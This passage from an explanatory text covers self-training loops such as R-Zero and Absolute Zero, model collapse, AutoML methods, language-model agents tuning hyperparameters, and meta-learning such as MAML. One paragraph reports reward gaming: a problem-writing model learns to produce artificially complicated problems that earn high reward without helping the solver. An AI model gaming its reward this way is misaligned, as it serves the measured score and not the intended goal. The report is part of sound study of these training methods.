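minus a penalty for questions that resemble others in the same batch. The reward is highest when half the answers agree, which favours questions at the edge of the Solver's ability. After this training the Challenger writes 8,000 questions, a program keeps those on which three to seven of the ten answers agree, and the Solver trains to give the majority answer. Then the next round begins.

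The table gives average scores on seven maths tests for a base model with 4 billion parameters. It also covers a variant in which one shared model played both roles. The researchers estimated how many labels were correct by comparing them with answers from Gemini, Google's language model.

| Round | Score, two copies | Correct labels | Score, shared model | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 42.6 | | 42.6 | |
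| 1 | 48.1 | 71.0% | 47.3 | 63.4% |
| 2 | 48.4 | 56.2% | 47.0 | 46.6% |
| 3 | 49.1 | 48.8% | 45.6 | 32.6% |
| 4 | 46.5 | 42.2% | 43.9 | 33.8% |

Most of the improvement came in the first round, and the fourth more than reversed the combined gains of the second and third. In a separate check against GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, the share of correct labels fell from 79 to 63 per cent over three rounds. So the exact share is uncertain, but both checks found a clear decline. One reason for the decline is that the questions got harder. The first-round Solver scored 59 per cent on first-round questions and 47 per cent on third-round questions.

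卡皮巴拉在硅谷's argument that R-Zero changes what a model studies but not how it learns is nearly right. However, training also changes the Challenger, which belongs to the improver φ in the equations for learner and improver because it selects the experience. Showing that training made the Challenger a better improver requires a matched comparison, and Huang and colleagues ran something close to one. With the same starting Solver, questions from an untrained Challenger raised the maths score by 1.8 points, and questions from a trained one raised it by 5.5. The trained Challenger was the better improver, although its training took extra computing. But people had fixed the reward, the filter and the subject, and the advantage did not keep growing.

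*Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) replaces the majority vote with code execution. The model might write a short Python function that sorts a list and removes duplicates, together with the input [3, 1, 3]. Python runs it and returns [1, 3]. The same model then has to work out the output, a possible input, or the function itself from the other two. Python also checks the answer, so a wrong answer can't become a label just because it was the most common. The reward for setting a task is 1 minus the average success rate, and zero if the model always or never succeeds. A task solved in two of eight attempts earns 0.75, so this formula favours harder tasks than R-Zero's does.

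Three versions of a coding model, with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters, gained 5.7, 10.2 and 13.2 points from this training. Practice on code also improved two 7-billion-parameter models at mathematics, by 10.9 and 15.2 points. But in a comparison by Huang and colleagues, R-Zero did better on mathematics than this method with all four base models, despite its unreliable labels. Exact checking evidently did not make up for the lack of direct practice on mathematics.

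### Why scores fall again

An average score can hide a lot of forgetting. *Phantom Gains* (2026) followed individual problems through three rounds of training. STaR raised the model's score on one set from 55.0 to 60.6 per cent, with the model learning to solve 149 problems and losing the ability to solve 106 others. With majority-vote labels, the score peaked at 60.5 in the second round and then fell to 59.0, while the number of lost problems rose from 59 to 88. For comparison, one round of distillation raised the score on problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, from 18.0 to 34.7 per cent, while none of the self-training methods exceeded 22.7.

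Wrong labels don't fully explain the decline in R-Zero. Huang and colleagues found that their smallest model began to get worse when 71 per cent of its labels were still correct, whereas the 4-billion-parameter model kept improving until fewer than half were. They suspect *model collapse*, the loss of variety that can occur when models train on model output.

When models train on other models' output, rare kinds of data disappear first. Suppose a model generates artificial birdsong, and 1 per cent of its clips are of bitterns. The next model trains on 100 of these clips. The chance that none of them is of a bittern is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37 per cent. If that happens, the next model never produces a bittern, and neither does any later model trained only on its output. *When Updating Stops Being Learning* (2026) cites several papers from 2024 on this kind of collapse, including one by Shumailov and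 colleagues.

A filter can make the loss of variety worse. Song and colleagues measured how often at least one of *k* answers to a question was right. This rate rose with each round of self-training for small *k* but fell for large *k*. The model gave its usual answers more reliably but produced fewer unusual ones, possibly because its own check had rejected rare but correct answers. Filters also favour easy problems. If a model solves an easy problem in nine of ten attempts and a hard one in one of ten, the easy problem contributes nine times as many examples. *Better, Faster* (2026) suggests that overfitting to easy examples may be why STaR and a similar method, ReST-EM, first improved and then declined over five rounds on medical exam questions.

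Rules against repetition help only with the kind of repetition they measure. When Huang and colleagues removed R-Zero's repetition penalty, the maths score after the first round was 45.8 instead of 48.1. But the penalty only compares wording within a single batch. *R-Diverse* (2026) points out that the Challenger can still repeat questions from earlier rounds, or ask for the same reasoning in different words, for example by replacing trains with boats.

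Models can also earn high rewards without doing what the researchers wanted. Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, argue that long runs stop improving because the model that writes the problems learns to write artificially complicated ones, which earn a high reward but don't help the solver improve. Sometimes performance drops abruptly. In *Phantom Gains*, a model rewarded for agreeing with its own majority answer fell from 20.8 to 6.4 per cent on AIME in a single round, when its text generation broke down, and recovered to 19.2 per cent in the next. The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) reports a study that found that collapse is the normal result when either the selection of training data or the link between reward and reality fails.

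### Fresh data and outside checks

Training on model output does not have to end in collapse. In the birdsong example, the volunteers could make each round's set from the original 100 recordings, one of them a bittern, and 100 new artificial clips. At least 1 in 200 clips would then always be a bittern.

Adding new data also helps. *RemoteZero* (2026) trained a model without human labels to answer questions about satellite and aerial images. With a fixed dataset, the improvement had shrunk to between 0.2 and 0.5 points by the sixth round, but it remained substantial when the researchers doubled the data for each new version. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) modifies R-Zero by showing the Challenger a few human examples and mixing human problems into the Solver's training. Human labels are also useful after R-Zero training. Huang and colleagues found that a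 model trained with R-Zero and then on labelled problems scored 2.35 points higher than one trained on the labelled problems alone.

Another approach is to slow the loop down. *On-Policy Self-Training* (2026) uses a running average of the student as the teacher, and the teacher also writes the problems and checks the answers. A change in the student has to persist over many batches before it has much effect on the next round.

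The strongest results so far combine an outside check with some control over the problems. Bailey and colleagues worked with proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can verify every step. They gave their model a third role, the *Guide*, which scores each new problem for how natural it is and how relevant it is to a list of unsolved target problems. After 200 rounds, their 7-billion-parameter model solved more problems than a 671-billion-parameter model given four attempts at each. Other loops stalled after two or three rounds. This one went much further, but its proof checker and target problems came from outside the loop.

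An exact check alone does not guarantee steady progress. *Teacher-Free Self-Training Amplifies but Does Not Compound* (2026) ran a STaR loop with such a check and measured the ceiling on what the model could achieve with the checker's help. The ceiling rose by 7.2 points in the first round and 1.9 in the second on easier problems, and by 5.1 and then 2.8 on harder ones. The gains shrank in all four independent training runs.

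For tasks without an exact check, the evaluator is usually another model, and a fixed judge can only teach distinctions that it already makes. Chu, Jeon and colleagues (2026), in *J-Zero*, therefore train the judge as well. Its own scores would be a circular source of training data, so they use pairs of answers in which one should be better because of how it came about. The Solver's answer should beat the Challenger's, since only the Solver has practised answering. And an answer put together from solved subtasks should beat one written in a single attempt. The judge gives each answer a score *J*, and its loss is

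loss = −ln σ( J(better answer) − J(worse answer) )

where σ turns the difference in scores into a probability. The system improved for at least ten rounds, while the rival methods got worse after two. The assumed rankings hold only on average, though, since a patchwork of partial solutions can be worse than a single good answer. And despite the "zero" in the name, the judge starts out as a ready-made model that others had already trained to score answers.

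In *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research*, Falck, Sabri and colleagues (2026) trained a model, Faraday, to reproduce figures from research papers by running new experiments. Gemini 2.5 Pro made the tasks by removing figures from papers, Claude Opus 4.7 wrote the marking scheme for each task, and GPT-5.5 marked the attempts. The researchers still wrote the instructions for the marking schemes and inspected every task by hand. They also paid 20 people with research training to rank attempts, so that they could check GPT-5.5's marking against these rankings.

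Faraday beat Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, by the judge's scores, on 60 per cent of the tasks from fields outside its training. It has only 27 billion parameters and uses GPT-5.5 to write its code. Human experts also preferred Faraday's work, but they reviewed only attempts where the judge had already put it ahead. Their preference confirms some of the judge's positive verdicts but gives little evidence about good work the judge may have marked down.

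## Automated hyperparameter setting

The researchers who trained a speech model on its own labels had to find the best number of passes by trial and error. Most hyperparameters require this because no formula gives the right value. *Automated machine learning*, or AutoML, uses a program that proposes settings, trains a model with them and uses the validation score to choose what to try next.

### Grid, random and Bayesian search

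The volunteer who tested three learning rates with three numbers of layers was running a *grid search*. The number of combinations in a grid grows quickly with the number of hyperparameters. Three values for each of 14 hyperparameters make 3¹⁴, or nearly 4.8 million. Grid search also wastes runs when some hyperparameters matter much more than others. If the number of layers hardly affects the bird classifier, her nine runs tested only three learning rates, three times each.

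*Random search* draws every setting at random from its range, so nine runs test nine different learning rates. James Bergstra and Yoshua Bengio made this argument for it in 2012, and researchers still use it as the baseline for cleverer methods. With 60 draws, the chance that at least one falls in the best 5 per cent of the search space is 1 − 0.95⁶⁰, or about 95 per cent, however many hyperparameters there are.

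Neither method learns from its earlier runs. *Bayesian optimisation* does, which makes it attractive when each run is expensive. For the bird classifier it would go like this:

1. Train the classifier with a few random settings and record the validation loss for each.
2. Fit a statistical model, often a *Gaussian process*, to these results. For any settings *h* it gives a predicted loss μ and an uncertainty σ, which is small near settings already tried and large far away from them.
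3. Use μ and σ to calculate the *expected improvement* for many candidates, and train the classifier with the candidate that has the highest value.
4. Add the new result, refit the statistical model and repeat until the budget runs out.

The expected improvement is the average amount by which a candidate would beat the lowest loss so far, *L*, if a worse result counts as zero:

EI(h) = E[ max(L − loss(h), 0) ] = (L − μ) × F(z) + σ × f(z), where z = (L − μ)/σ

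Here *f* is the height of the standard bell curve at *z*, and *F* is the area under the curve to the left of *z*. Suppose the lowest loss so far is 0.50. One candidate, close to settings already tried, has a predicted loss of 0.48 and an uncertainty of 0.01, so its expected improvement is 0.020. Another, in an unexplored region, has a predicted loss of 0.52 and an uncertainty of 0.10, so its expected improvement is 0.031. The program tries the second candidate because it could be much better than the current best, although it will probably be worse. If its loss turns out to be 0.60, refitting the model will lower the expected improvement in that region, and the program may well try the first candidate next.

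The program now chooses what to try instead of the volunteer, but someone still has to pick the statistical model and decide how smoothly to assume the loss varies with the settings. *Hyperband* (Li, Jamieson and colleagues, 2016) cites earlier work in which standard Bayesian optimisation did about as well as random search when there were many hyperparameters.

### Stopping bad runs early

A program can also save computing time by abandoning bad settings before training has finished. In *successive halving*, it starts many runs, stops the worst after a short time and trains the rest for longer. Despite the name, each round often keeps a third of the runs instead of half. With 27 settings for the bird classifier, the program could train all 27 for one epoch (one pass through the training data), the best 9 for three epochs, the best 3 for nine, and the best one for 27. Each round takes 27 epochs,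 so the total is 108, compared with 729 for training all 27 settings fully. If the program continues each surviving run from where it stopped, the total is 81.

The danger is that a good setting may start slowly. Suppose two learning rates give these validation accuracies:

| Learning rate | 1 epoch | 3 epochs | 9 epochs | 27 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 52% | 58% | 61% | 62% |
| 0.003 | 31% | 47% | 66% | 74% |

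The lower rate is much better in the end, but the program drops it if nine other settings are ahead of it after one epoch.

A longer first round would protect slow starters, but then the same budget would cover fewer settings. Nobody knows in advance which matters more, so Hyperband, a method by Li and colleagues, runs successive halving several times with first rounds of different lengths. With a maximum of 27 epochs per setting, it starts 27 settings at one epoch each, then 12 new ones at three epochs, 6 at nine and 4 at the full 27. The last run is plain random search, so it won't discard a slow starter that happens to be among its four settings.

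Li and colleagues tested Hyperband on three sets of images and found it more than 20 times faster than random search. On one of the three, photographs of house numbers, a Bayesian method with its own early stopping did better. *DEHB* (2021) points out that Hyperband draws its settings at random and learns nothing from earlier ones, so it can fall behind Bayesian optimisation in longer searches. The paper's own method builds on Hyperband to address this weakness. BOHB, from 2018, combines Hyperband with Bayesian optimisation by using a statistical model to propose the settings that Hyperband then tests.

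### Changing settings during training, and searching for designs

All these methods look for one value of each hyperparameter and keep it for the whole run, although a learning rate that suits the start of training is often too high for the end. In 2017, Max Jaderberg and colleagues at DeepMind introduced *population-based training*, which changes hyperparameters during the run. A program could train ten copies of the bird classifier side by side, each with its own learning rate. Every five epochs, it would replace the parameters and learning rates of the two worst copies with those of the two best, then multiply each copied learning rate by 0.8 or 1.2. The learning rate of the final best copy would therefore have changed during training without a preset schedule. On a set of three-dimensional game levels, the method raised the average score of DeepMind's game-playing systems from 93 to 106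 per cent of human performance. Because it compares copies every few epochs, it can, like successive halving, discard one that improves slowly at first but would have done well later.

*Architecture search* chooses the design of the network itself, such as which kinds of layer to use and how to connect them. In 2016 Barret Zoph and Quoc Le at Google trained one network to write descriptions of others, using the validation accuracy of those networks as its reward. They trained 12,800 designs, using 800 graphics processors at a time. Later methods such as ENAS need far less computation because they train one large network that contains all the candidates as parts.

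Much of the apparent success of these methods, however, probably came from the experts who designed the search space. In 2019 Liam Li and Ameet Talwalkar compared several of the methods with random search over the same designs. Random search with early stopping did at least as well as ENAS on both of their tests, one with images and one with text. The likely reason is that the experts had filled the space with building blocks they already knew to work. If nearly every design in a space scores between 96 and 97 per cent, a clever search can beat a random one by at most about a point. The final score alone therefore doesn't show how much the search contributed.

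### Tuning a small model and training a large one

These methods cost too much to use on the largest models, where even one full training run is a major expense. Tuning a small model costs less, but its settings may not work for a larger one because the best learning rate usually changes with size. Each unit in a network adds up signals from the previous layer. If that layer is sixteen times as wide, the unit adds up sixteen times as many signals. Training pushes many of them in the same direction, so a learning rate that suited the small network can be far too large.

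The *maximal update parametrisation*, or µP, corrects for this by scaling each layer's starting values and learning rate according to its width. With Adam, a widely used training rule, the learning rate of the middle layers is inversely proportional to the width. A rate of 0.008 that works at a width of 256 becomes 0.0005 at a width of 4,096. Greg Yang and colleagues, who introduced the method, reported in 2022 that they had tuned a model with 40 million parameters and transferred the settings to a version of GPT-3 with 6.7 billion. The large model beat the published results for that size, and the tuning used 7 per cent as much computing as the training. Some settings do not transfer reliably, such as those that limit overfitting, which depend on the amount of data.

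People derived the µP rule mathematically, and the computer only applies it. But µP makes automated search more useful, because hyperparameters that a program finds on a small model are more likely to work on a large one.

Random search, Gaussian processes and TPE are now old methods, but researchers in 2026 still compare new ways of tuning with them. TPE, a Bayesian method from 2011, sorts past trials into good and bad ones and proposes settings more typical of the good ones. The main change is that a language model can now propose the settings or rewrite the training code that contains them.

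### Karpathy's autoresearch

In March 2026 Andrej Karpathy, a founding employee of OpenAI, published *autoresearch*, a small program that has a coding agent improve the training of a small language model. *‘The Karpathy Loop’* (Kahn, 2026) describes how the agent edits 630 lines of training code, runs an experiment, checks the score and tries again. The agent may change anything in that code, including the network design, the learning rule and the batch size. Karpathy wrote the agent's instructions and fixed the scoring method and the five-minute time limit for each run.

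In two days the agent ran 700 experiments and found 20 changes that helped. Together they made a somewhat larger model train 11 per cent faster. Since the changes still worked on another model, there is good evidence that they were not just luck. As Kahn notes, though, the agent was improving a much smaller and simpler model than the one it runs on, so it was not improving itself.

Some critics said Karpathy had rediscovered AutoML. He answered that older architecture search was "totally useless by comparison", because his agent can write any code, learn from earlier experiments and look things up on the internet. We can't tell from the 11 per cent improvement whether his agent is better, since an older method might also have found improvements in 700 tries.

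*Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?* (Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues, 2026) compares nine methods on the same task as Karpathy's agent. Each method had 24 hours of training time, and every search was repeated three times. Some methods could only choose values for 14 hyperparameters, while others could rewrite the training code. The score is the validation loss in bits per byte of text, and Karpathy's original settings give about 0.991. The table shows a selection of the results, with the spread between repeats and the share of runs that crashed because they ran out of memory.

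| Method | What it can change | Best loss | Crashed runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random search | 14 settings | 0.9873 ± 0.0021 | 56% |
| TPE | 14 settings | 0.9768 ± 0.0019 | 11% |
| CMA-ES | 14 settings | 0.9785 ± 0.0036 | 16% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 14 settings | 0.9904 ± 0.0002 | 1% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | Training code | 0.9814 ± 0.0046 | 12% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Training code | 0.9770 ± 0.0027 | 5% |
| CMA-ES with Opus 4.6 | 14 settings | 0.9739 ± 0.0012 | 17% |

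CMA-ES draws its settings from a normal distribution and gradually moves and reshapes it towards the best results. Qwen3.5-27B, an open language model, did worse than random search when it had to pick values for the 14 settings. It stayed close to where it started and barely improved on Karpathy's defaults. It did much better when it could edit the code, and Opus 4.6 did better still.

On this evidence, Opus and TPE are level, since the gap between them is 0.0002, about a tenth of the spread between repeats. This doesn't support Ferreira and colleagues' conclusion that even Opus falls short of the best classical method. The comparison favors the agents in one respect, because it doesn't count the time the language models take to produce their proposals. TPE, a method from 2011 with access to 14 numbers, matched a 2026 model that could rewrite the whole training program, which makes Karpathy's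 "not even close" hard to defend for this task.

The best result came from a combination that Ferreira and colleagues call Centaur. CMA-ES proposes settings as usual, but in 30 per cent of the trials a language model receives the proposal and the current shape of the cloud, and may change the settings. In one trial it changed a batch size of 61 to 64, since graphics processors work best with powers of two, and replaced the proposed attention pattern with one that needs less memory. CMA-ES works only with numbers, so it could have learned such things only by trial and error. However, it keeps an exact record of the search, which the smaller language models did badly. LLAMBO, a method that uses a language model to predict results, was given the full history of crashes and still crashed in about half its runs.

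### When agents beat classical methods

Two later benchmarks are more favourable to agents. *AgentHPOBench* (Huai, Fan and colleagues, 2026) took 30 training programs from recent research and gave each method five attempts to improve the settings. A score of 0 matches the starting settings, and 1 matches the result the original researchers reported. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.407 and GPT-5.5 scored 0.305, while a version of BOHB scored 0.018, random search −0.034 and TPE −0.113.

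Part of this gap comes from the scoring, which counts only the fifth attempt, even if an earlier one was better. This puts random search at a disadvantage, because its fifth draw is no better on average than its first. In practice, anyone using it would keep the best of the five. The agents also received the training logs and a description of the task, whereas the classical methods received only settings and scores. Five attempts are also very few for a method that starts with no information about the problem.

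Even so, the agents used feedback from earlier attempts, not only knowledge of good defaults. When Huai and colleagues withheld the results of those attempts from Qwen3-32B, another open model, its score fell from 0.148 to 0.052. The better agents were still unreliable. After five rounds of tuning, Sonnet's settings were better than the starting ones on 23 of the 30 tasks, and equal or worse on the other seven.

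*A Closer Look at Agentic BBO* (Chen, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent based on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on several kinds of search problem, keeping the best result so far instead of the last one. On hyperparameters, the agent scored 0.554, ahead of a Gaussian process at 0.432 and random search at 0.273. Most of the score is an average over the whole search, which rewards methods that find a good result early.

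The agent's advantage comes from what it already knows about the settings. If it reads "learning rate", for example, it can draw on what people have written about learning rates. The researchers tested this on six practical problems, including hyperparameters, databases and chip layouts, by hiding the names of the task and its settings so that the agent saw only anonymous numbers. Its average score fell from 0.595 to 0.465. In another experiment, the agent began the search and TuRBO, a classical optimiser, finished it. This scored 0.570, practically the same as the agent alone (0.569), while TuRBO alone scored 0.475.

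The three groups' results are reasonably consistent if knowledge matters most at the beginning. With five attempts, a classical method has hardly any data to learn from, and an agent that knows roughly what a sensible learning rate looks like does far better. Ferreira and colleagues allowed about 300 attempts, enough for TPE to learn the same things from data. The newest language models may be doing better against classical methods, but not by much so far. On a single hyperparameter task, Chen and colleagues measured 0.617 for GPT-6 Astra and 0.585 for a Gaussian process, and three of the seven language models did worse than the Gaussian process.

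There is also weaker evidence that agents can be good at choosing between designs. *Auto Researching, not hyperparameter tuning* (Li, 2026) analysed 10,469 experiments in which two agents looked for a way to detect collisions in dashcam videos. The choice of design explained 94 per cent of the variation in scores, and other settings explained 6 per cent. But if the options include some very unsuitable designs, design will explain most of the variation no matter who chooses. The paper also gives 0.9245 as the best score in one place and values above 0.98 in another, so its figures need checking before anyone relies on them.

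### The search space, the objective and the budget

Ferreira and colleagues had a program pick out the 14 hyperparameters from the training code automatically, but they set the ranges by hand, so methods restricted to this list could not find good values outside those ranges. The agents that edited code did not have this restriction, but they still had to lower the same loss within the same five minutes, on data they could not change. A five-minute limit favours small changes that help immediately, much as successive halving favours settings that improve quickly at first, so an idea that helps only in a week-long run will appear to fail.

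The objective causes a subtler problem in long searches. Suppose a hundred settings all give a bird classifier that is right 80 per cent of the time. With 500 validation clips, chance typically makes the measured accuracy vary by about 1.8 points in either direction. If these errors were independent, the luckiest of the hundred would score about 84.5 per cent, and the luckiest of a thousand nearly 86. Accuracy would appear to improve steadily during the search even though the classifier had not improved. Real classifiers trained on the same clips make many of the same mistakes, which reduces the effect but doesn't eliminate it, and a program that can run thousands of trials overnight is more exposed to it than a volunteer who runs nine. The separate test clips would reveal the false progress only if the program never used them in its search.

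### Narrow and generalised AutoML

Liu (2018), in *A Very Brief and Critical Discussion on AutoML*, argued that adding more automation doesn't free people from choosing settings. Bayesian optimisation replaces the expert who sets the learning rate, but it has its own settings, such as the type of statistical model and the formula for choosing which candidates to try. Another program can choose those, as in some meta-learning methods, but however many programs are added, a human expert has to configure the outermost one. Liu called this *narrow AutoML*, because it reduces the need for experts without removing it. *Generalised AutoML* would need no expert, and Liu considered it close in spirit to general intelligence but saw many obstacles to it.

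The regress matters only as much as the outermost settings affect the results. If almost any choice works, the expert who makes it contributes very little. Hyperband has a setting for the share of runs to drop in each round, and Li and colleagues found that the results hardly depend on it. Other outer settings matter a great deal. When Qwen3.5-27B controlled 80 per cent of the trials in Centaur instead of 30 per cent, the loss rose from 0.9763 to 0.9902, which is worse than CMA-ES achieved alone. The software around an agent also affects the results. In the tests by Huai and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.407 with the benchmark's own software and 0.332 with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool.

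Agents that edit code have weakened a different part of Liu's argument. In 2018 an expert had to define the search space in advance, and the program could not leave it. Karpathy's agent instead needs a working training program to start from, a page of instructions in plain English and a score. Agents can also take over some of the outer loop. Chen and colleagues had a language model write optimisation programs and tested them on new problems. The programs averaged 0.501, compared with 0.451 for a standard Gaussian process, although quality varied a lot between programs.

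Liu's definition rules out help from experts, and someone who wants a better model need not be an expert. Tobias Lütke, the head of the software company Shopify, told an agent to make a model of company data better and faster, left it running overnight, and reported a 19 per cent gain from 37 experiments the next morning. By that standard, generalised AutoML looks much closer than it did in 2018 for problems with a quick and trustworthy score. But someone still has to know whether the score can be trusted, because an agent could rewrite all of the bird classifier's training code and the classifier could still learn the wrong name for the willow tits.

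## Meta-learning: training a system to learn new tasks

A hyperparameter search usually starts over when the task changes. If volunteers at a second reserve with different birds wanted a classifier, they would have to label thousands of clips and repeat the search. Meta-learning uses the similarities between such tasks. After training on clips from sixty regions, a system might learn to identify the birds of a new region from a handful of clips per species.

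A whole region now plays the part that a single clip plays in ordinary training. For each region, the inner loop trains a classifier on a few clips per species, and the outer loop measures its loss on other clips from the same region. The outer loop then changes something that all the regions share, here called ω:

minimise over ω: Σ L( A(ω, a few clips from region i), other clips from region i )

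A is the inner loop, which turns ω and a few clips into a classifier. L is the loss of that classifier, and the sum runs over the regions. Methods differ mainly in what ω is. It can be the parameters that every classifier starts from, the formula that turns gradients into parameter updates, or the parameters of a network that learns from the examples in its input.

### Learning where to start

Finn, Abbeel and Levine (2017), in *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks*, let the outer loop choose the starting parameters θ. Their method, MAML, works with any model that learns by gradient descent. For each task *i* it takes one ordinary training step (or a few) from the shared start, and then adjusts the start:

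θᵢ′ = θ − α ∇Lᵢ(θ)

θ ← θ − β ∇ Σ Lᵢ(θᵢ′)

The outer loop measures the loss after the inner step but updates the parameters the model had before that step. Starting parameters are therefore good if one inner step from them leads to a low loss, even if the model does badly before taking it.

In a simple example, a model has a single parameter θ, and each task has its own target *a* and the loss (θ − a)². The gradient is 2(θ − a), so an inner step of size 0.25 moves θ halfway to the target and cuts the loss to a quarter. The training tasks are a = 1 and a = 3. From θ = 0, the losses after one step are 0.25 and 2.25. With an outer step size of β = 0.5, the outer loop moves the starting value of θ from 0 to 1, then to 1.5, and on towards 2. From θ = 2, both losses after one inner step are 0.25, which is the lowest total possible from any starting value.

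Suppose a new task has a = 10. One step takes θ from 2 to 6, and the loss is 16. The model can still learn the task with more steps, but training on tasks with a = 1 and a = 3 did little to prepare it for this one. With a = −10, the training makes the result worse, because the loss after one step is 36 from the learned start and 25 from zero.

In this example, plain pretraining on both tasks would also have arrived at θ = 2. The two methods give different results when some tasks are quicker to learn than others. If the second loss is instead 2(θ − 3)², which is steeper, one inner step with step size 0.25 lands exactly on 3 from any starting point. Pretraining minimises the sum of the losses before any adaptation, so it settles at θ = 2.33. One step from there leaves a loss of 0.44 on the first task and zero on the second. MAML settles on θ = 1 as its starting point, where the first task needs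 no learning and the second needs a single step, so both losses are zero after adaptation.

Finn and colleagues showed the same difference with sine waves. Each task was a wave with its own height and phase, and the model had to reconstruct it from a few points. Pretraining on all the waves fails here because they have different values at the same input, so no single curve fits them all. The MAML model could reconstruct a wave from five points. Even when all the points lay in one half of the range, it got the other half roughly right, because it had learned that the curves repeat.

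On MiniImagenet, a standard test with photographs, the model has to distinguish five kinds of object that are new to it, so guessing scores 20 per cent. With one example of each, MAML scored 48.7 per cent and ordinary fine-tuning 28.9. With five examples of each, the scores were 63.1 and 49.8. MAML also helped simulated robots adapt to running in a new direction or at a new speed, and a single gradient step clearly improved their performance. On some of these tasks, conventional pretraining was worse than starting from random weights.

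The outer gradient takes a lot of computation because it requires differentiating the inner gradient. In the one-parameter example, the chain rule multiplies the gradient after the step by 1 − 0.25 × 2 = 0.5, and in a large network this factor becomes a huge table of second derivatives. When Finn and colleagues left this factor out, the MiniImagenet scores were almost unchanged, at 48.1 and 63.2 per cent, and the network computations ran about a third faster.

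### Fast learning or good features?

MAML's results have two possible explanations. The outer loop may have found a starting point from which the whole network can change quickly to suit a new task, or it may have found a representation that already suits all the tasks, so that hardly anything needs to change. *Rapid Learning or Feature Reuse?* (Raghu et al., 2019) tested these explanations by freezing layers during the inner loop and by comparing the network's internal representations before and after it. The results strongly supported the second explanation, feature reuse. The paper also introduced ANIL, a simpler method that trains only the last layer in the inner loop and performed about as well as MAML.

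MAML therefore looks much like the encoder that the reserve could train on unlabelled birdsong and then combine with a linear probe. The gain is real, but it comes mostly from having useful features rather than from a new way of learning.

*Meta-ticket* (2022), a later paper on finding networks that learn from few examples, qualifies this by discussing BOIL, a method that does the reverse of ANIL. BOIL freezes the last layer and trains the rest in the inner loop. It did better than both MAML and ANIL when the new tasks came from a different dataset than the training tasks. Reusing features made for birdsong is enough if the new birds resemble the old ones, but those features may be wrong if the sixty-first region is a coral reef, and then a method that can change them has an advantage. MiniImagenet and Omniglot, the handwriting test researchers most often used alongside it, both draw their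 new tasks from the same collection as the old ones, so neither test could show this difference.

### Learning the update rule

MAML keeps gradient descent and learns where it starts. A *learned optimiser* replaces the rule itself. A small network reads the gradient and a memory *h* of earlier steps, and outputs the change to each parameter:

θ(t+1) = θ(t) + g(∇L(θ(t)), h(t); ω)

The outer loop adjusts ω so that models trained with this rule reach a low loss quickly.

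In the one-parameter example, an outer loop that learns the step size for tasks with loss (θ − a)² will set it to 0.5, because θ − 0.5 × 2(θ − a) = a. This rule solves every task of this form in one step, even a = 10, where the learned start had left a loss of 16 because it works well only for nearby targets. But the rule's success still depends on what the training tasks had in common, which here is the steepness of the loss. If a new task has the steeper loss 4(θ − a)², the same rule overshoots, triples the distance to the target and multiplies the loss by nine.

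Real learned optimisers can also fail on networks that differ from those they were trained on. In 2016 Marcin Andrychowicz and colleagues at DeepMind trained one on small networks that recognised handwritten digits. It beat the standard hand-designed rules on those networks and still worked on one with twice as many hidden units. It failed when they replaced the function that each unit applies to its input with another common one. A learned update rule also doesn't necessarily beat a good starting point. In the comparison by Finn and colleagues, a method that learned both scored 43.4 per cent on MiniImagenet with one example per class, about five points below MAML, which learns only the starting point.

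The obvious remedy is a wider range of training tasks. VeLO, which Luke Metz and colleagues at Google published in 2022, was trained on a very large variety of networks and datasets, using about 4,000 TPU-months of computing (a TPU is Google's chip for machine learning). Metz and colleagues reported that it needed no tuning. Fady Rezk and colleagues tested it the following year on a standard set of training problems and found that it had a setting that needed adjusting for each problem, and that it was no faster than existing rules. VeLO therefore worked much further beyond its training tasks than the 2016 optimiser did, but it had not yet beaten hand-designed rules in practice.

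### Learning from the prompt

A language model can learn a task without any change to its parameters. If the prompt reads "3 → 7, 5 → 11, 10 → 21, 4 →", a good model continues with 9, having worked out from the examples that it should double the number and add one. This is *in-context learning*. The examples change only the numbers that the network computes while it reads, so the model doesn't retain what it learned once the prompt is gone.

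In-context learning also fits the two-level objective. The inner loop is the model reading its input, and the outer loop is the training that set its parameters. Text contains many passages that start with a few cases of a pattern and continue with more, such as price lists, conjugation tables and exam papers. A model that picks up the pattern early predicts the rest better, so nobody had to divide the text into tasks. Earlier researchers did create tasks deliberately, training networks with a memory to read a small dataset and then classify new examples. Finn and colleagues found that MAML outperformed these networks on image tests with few examples.

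In 2023, Allan Raventós and colleagues studied how far this kind of learning extends beyond the training tasks. Each task was a hidden set of weights, and the model saw pairs of inputs and outputs produced by those weights before predicting the next output. After training on a small number of weight sets, the model behaved as though no others existed. Given data from a new set, it answered with a blend of the training sets. Beyond a certain number of training tasks, its behaviour came close to ridge regression, a textbook method that works for any weights. With enough variety in training, the model had learned a general procedure, though all the tasks were still the same type of problem.

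In *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence*, a monograph on systems that configure themselves, Kriuk (2026) gives large language models only partial credit for this ability. Kriuk argues that most of their adaptation happens around the model, as people write prompts, choose what to retrieve and fine-tune it. This description was more accurate when people had to write each prompt. Agents now gather their own examples and test results, though people still choose the tools and the task.

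### A reinforcement-learning rule found by a machine

In reinforcement learning an agent acts, receives rewards and has to find out which actions brought them. (Agents in this sense need not be language models. Those in the following experiments are small networks that play games.) The update rule matters a great deal here, because a reward may come long after the action that earned it. DQN, a well-known rule from DeepMind, trains the agent to estimate the total future reward of each action. Its target for the estimate is

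reward now + 0.99 × highest estimate for the next situation

If an action brings a reward of 1 and the best estimate for the next situation is 10, the rule multiplies the 10 by a discount of 0.99 and adds the reward, which gives a target of 10.9. It then moves the old estimate slightly towards that target. People invented the idea of such estimates, the target and the discount.

*disco rl* (Oh, Kemaev and colleagues, 2025), the web page for a paper in *Nature*, describes a rule that a machine found. The rule is a neural network, called the *meta-network*, that takes as input an agent's actions, rewards and predictions. It sets the agent's loss by producing targets for the actions and predictions. Some of these predictions are lists of numbers with no assigned meaning, and what they come to represent depends entirely on the meta-network.

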